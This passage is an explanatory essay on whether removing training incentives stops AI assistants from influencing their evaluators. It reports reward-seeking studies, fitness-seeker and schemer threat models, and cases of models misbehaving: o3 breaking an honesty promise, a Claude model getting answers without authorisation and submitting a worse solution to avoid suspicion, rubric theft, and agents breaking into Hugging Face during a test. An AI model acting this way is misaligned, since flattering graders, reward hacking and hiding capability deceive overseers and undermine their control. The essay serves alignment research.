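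But a penalty, like a reward for protecting the reviewer, again gives the assistant an instrumental control incentive on the reviewer's measured state. The assistant could gain by coaching the reviewer to fill in the questionnaire as they did last month. The combination also doesn't stop influence that comes with better work. If the questionnaire registers only 0.2 of A's shift, A again scores 0.92 and beats B, even though its effect on the reviewer adds nothing to its score.

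The company could also keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the finished assistant, an option that Uesato and colleagues mention. The assistant would then get no practice against that detector, but it might still learn to evade it by training against a similar one. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the monitor used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other language models not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The researchers suspect that stronger monitors or better instructions might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

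## Trained models that influence evaluators without being rewarded for it

Suppose a frozen model of the reviewer marks all of an assistant's reports, so pleasing the real reviewer earns the assistant nothing. The assistant might still open three in ten of its emails to the reviewer with a compliment, a habit it learned earlier in training, when chatbot users rated its answers and tended to like praise. The frozen model marks only the text of the report, so the compliment doesn't affect the mark.

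Training on those marks won't remove the habit. Let $q$ be the probability that the assistant includes a compliment, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the marks with and without one. If a single parameter (the log-odds of a compliment) controls $q$, the average policy-gradient update to it is proportional to

$$q(1-q)(r_1 - r_0).$$

The marks are the same with or without compliments, so the average update is zero and the compliments continue. If compliments lowered the marks, the update would reduce them, but only weakly when they are rare. The update is about 250 times weaker when the probability of a compliment is $q = 0.001$ than when it is $q = 0.5$. A situation that never comes up in training produces no update.

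An incentive analysis describes what an optimal policy could gain from influencing its evaluators. Even if there is nothing to gain, a trained model may still seek influence. An optimal policy can include compliments to the evaluators, because they don't reduce its reward. A neural network may also fall short of the optimum, or match it on the training tasks and then behave differently on others.

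### What the designers concede

Uesato and colleagues define their convergence incentive by how a policy behaves in the limit, leaving aside exploration and generalisation. Their convergence proof for Q-learning applies to a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a neural network, the same parameters govern many situations, so an update about one report can change how the model writes another. The researchers leave open whether an agent could still have tampering incentives after good checks had prevented tampering during training. They suggest starting with linear models, which are among the simplest that share parameters between situations. They also say that analysing the trained models themselves may be desirable, but that nobody yet knows how feasible this is.

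Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't guarantee how the trained policy behaves either. Myopic training can produce behaviour that extends over many steps, just as language models trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs. The paper also cites Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic optimisation in 2020 because a network might learn to carry out its own optimisation process.

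An accident in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment shows how a model's earlier habit can persist even when training rewards the opposite behaviour. In one run, they mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so training rewarded the model for using nationality in its rewritten applications. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still didn't mention nationality and encoded it in its wording instead. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this limited what it tried during training. A habit of flattering people could persist in the same way.

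### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model can also acquire a more general tendency to do whatever it expects to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

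To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies the same task. They left the grader's preference out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

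Researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during training that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with its supervisor and breaking it to finish some coding.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
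|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely on average to side with the grader over users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training. Both early copies broke the promise less often than the model had before reading the documents, so the documents had some effect of their own. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient.

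A model that acts to satisfy its grader has a reason to influence the grader whenever that would raise the score, although siding with a grader is different from influencing one. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then tried to control what an evaluator would conclude by submitting a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

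These results also show a limit of the frozen model. It gives a plain report 6 and a flattering one 5. An assistant that wrongly believes the live reviewer is marking expects 6 for the plain report and 8 for the flattering one, so it flatters. Training on the frozen model's marks may correct this belief, but after deployment there may be no marks to correct it.

Models also try to cheat on evaluations, whose scores don't normally feed back into training. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that every model they tested exploited flaws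 in its instructions at non-negligible rates in most of eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises his joint investigation with METR. The case didn't test a design that removes the incentive to influence the evaluator, so it doesn't show whether such a design would have prevented the attack.

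People disagree about how far reward-seeking explains models' everyday behaviour. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that a model seeking reward unconditionally would be much less useful in ordinary work than current models are, because it would keep trying strategies that are rewarded only in training. Another replies that this gives too much weight to personal experience, and that other users report worse behaviour. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a model could be helpful in conversation and still focus on the grader in coding tasks.

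### When only some training is free of the incentive

Models usually go through several kinds of training, and a designer may control only one of them. *Demand characteristics*, a LessWrong essay, proposes that language models learn from their initial training text that reward models and alignment tests exist, but have no inherent drive to score well. On this view, any interest in pleasing evaluators has to come from later training.

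Training that rewards cheating seems to create such an interest. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. The contrasting documents shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. The model had not trained on the tests used in this comparison, so learning to cheat had made it more responsive to graders outside its training.

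Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. *Inoculation prompting* is a partial remedy in which the training prompt asks for the hack, so the rewarded behaviour is also the requested behaviour. They note that this can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

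For the company, this means that making the last stage incentive-free may not undo what the earlier ones taught. Suppose training alternates between marks from the real reviewer, which favour flattery by 8 to 6, and marks from the frozen model, which favour plain reports by 6 to 5. If one shared habit governs both and a fraction $f$ of the training uses the frozen model, the average advantage of flattery is

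$$2(1-f) - f = 2 - 3f.$$

The company would need to use the frozen model for more than two thirds of the training to discourage flattery on average. But the compliments that leave the text unchanged earn 3 extra points from the reviewer and lose none under the frozen model, so training favours them as long as any of it uses the reviewer's own marks.

The assistant might instead learn a separate habit for each kind of training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes a model that learns that graders check for different things on different kinds of task. Alignment training on one kind of task would then be unlikely to carry over to another. The company's assistant could write plain reports because it recognises them as reports, yet flatter the reviewer when discussing the same report in a chat window.

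### Fitness-seeking

Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking belongs to a broader family of motives. A *fitness-seeker* is an AI that seeks influence over how it behaves in deployment, or something that leads closely to that influence, such as reward. This motive is simple and applies to every task. A *schemer*, which pursues these things for some further goal, needs an extra step of reasoning that might weaken during training because it never affects the score.

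The essay distinguishes three central motives. A *reward-on-the-episode* seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. A *return-on-the-action* seeker cares only about the *return*, the quantity that reinforces its present action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return includes later rewards, but under a one-step method such as MONA it is just the present reward plus approval. A *deployment influence* seeker wants to be the model that does the work after release, even if that means giving up reward.

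Suppose the assistant writes one report on Monday and another on Tuesday. On Monday, it could also persuade the reviewer to adopt an easier checklist. The effort would lower Monday's mark from 1.0 to 0.9, but the new checklist would raise Tuesday's from 1.0 to 1.5.

| Motive under a one-step objective | Without persuasion | With persuasion | Does it persuade the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on the action | 1.0 | 0.9 | No |
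| Reward on the episode, if each report is an episode | 1.0 | 0.9 | No |
| Reward on the episode, if it counts both reports | 2.0 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Influence in deployment | Depends on who decides | Depends on who decides | Only if that makes deployment more likely |

Only the return-on-the-action seeker follows the one-step objective regardless of episode length, but it would still mislead the reviewer about Monday's report if that raised Monday's mark. Redwood Research notes that MONA favours this motive over reward-on-the-episode seeking but doesn't necessarily produce it. Training could instead leave a mixture of other drives. If the training tasks never offer a chance to change the checklist, an assistant that counts the marks on both reports writes the same reports and earns the same marks as one that counts only the current report's mark, so training can't select between them.

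The essay also suggests a way to avoid losing performance. After training a return-on-the-action seeker with MONA, developers could set the approval to zero for deployment tasks and tell the model that each action's return now equals the reward for the whole episode. The model would then coordinate its actions to earn that reward. Redwood Research thinks such a model could still be safer, because a single action offers little scope for taking over. But MONA had removed the model's incentive to make a reviewer more lenient early in an episode, and this change would restore it.

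Changing the training objective does even less about a deployment influence seeker. If the company decides which assistant to release partly on the reviewer's impression, that impression matters to such an assistant even if it doesn't affect any marks. This motive is also harder to detect. Redwood Research proposes *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training in an isolated container. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would in theory take the maximum reward, even knowing that the developers might then not deploy it, whereas an influence seeker would refuse the offer to stay in use. Developers who keep rejecting models that fail these tests may therefore end up with influence seekers or schemers.

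These types are idealised, and the essay says real models will probably have mixed motives. A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, calls its own analysis inherently speculative. It adds that motives might change after release, a change that tests before release would miss. For example, one copy of a model might take on a more ambitious goal during a difficult task, then pass it to other copies through shared memory.

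### What removing the incentive still does

The main reply to these concerns is that even if a model influences its evaluators, training no longer reinforces that behavior. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, models tried multi-step hacks under both MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced the hacks.

The earlier formula suggests that removing the incentive prevents a rare habit from taking over but is slow to eliminate it. Suppose the assistant flatters in 1% of its reports, each update follows the average, and the learning rate is 0.1. If flattery earns 2 extra points from the real reviewer, the share of reports with flattery reaches 50% after about 540 updates. If flattery loses 1 point under the frozen model, the same number of updates lowers that share to about 0.65%.

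This argument for removing the incentive is strong when influence is rare at the start and the designer controls most of the later training, but weaker when earlier stages have already made influence common and easy. The argument also holds only if training can distinguish the unwanted motive by its behaviour. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader gets high marks, so training on those marks cannot penalise the motive. Penalising the bad behaviour the model does show may only teach it what that grader checks.

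Removing the incentive can help with a reward-seeking assistant if it knows the incentive is gone. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to adjust quickly to new information about what earns reward, and recommends that developers describe the reward honestly so that models learn to trust those descriptions. The company could tell the assistant that a frozen model marks its work. An assistant that flattered only for marks would then have no reason to continue, but one that compliments people out of habit might.

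The company could adapt the method of contrasting documents to find out which kind of assistant it has. It would train one copy on documents implying that the live reviewer marks the reports, and another on documents implying that the frozen model does. If both copies include compliments in 30% of their emails, the likely cause is habit. If the first copy includes them much more often, the assistant is responding to what it believes about the reviewer's role, and may look for other ways to influence the reviewer when it thinks they would help it.
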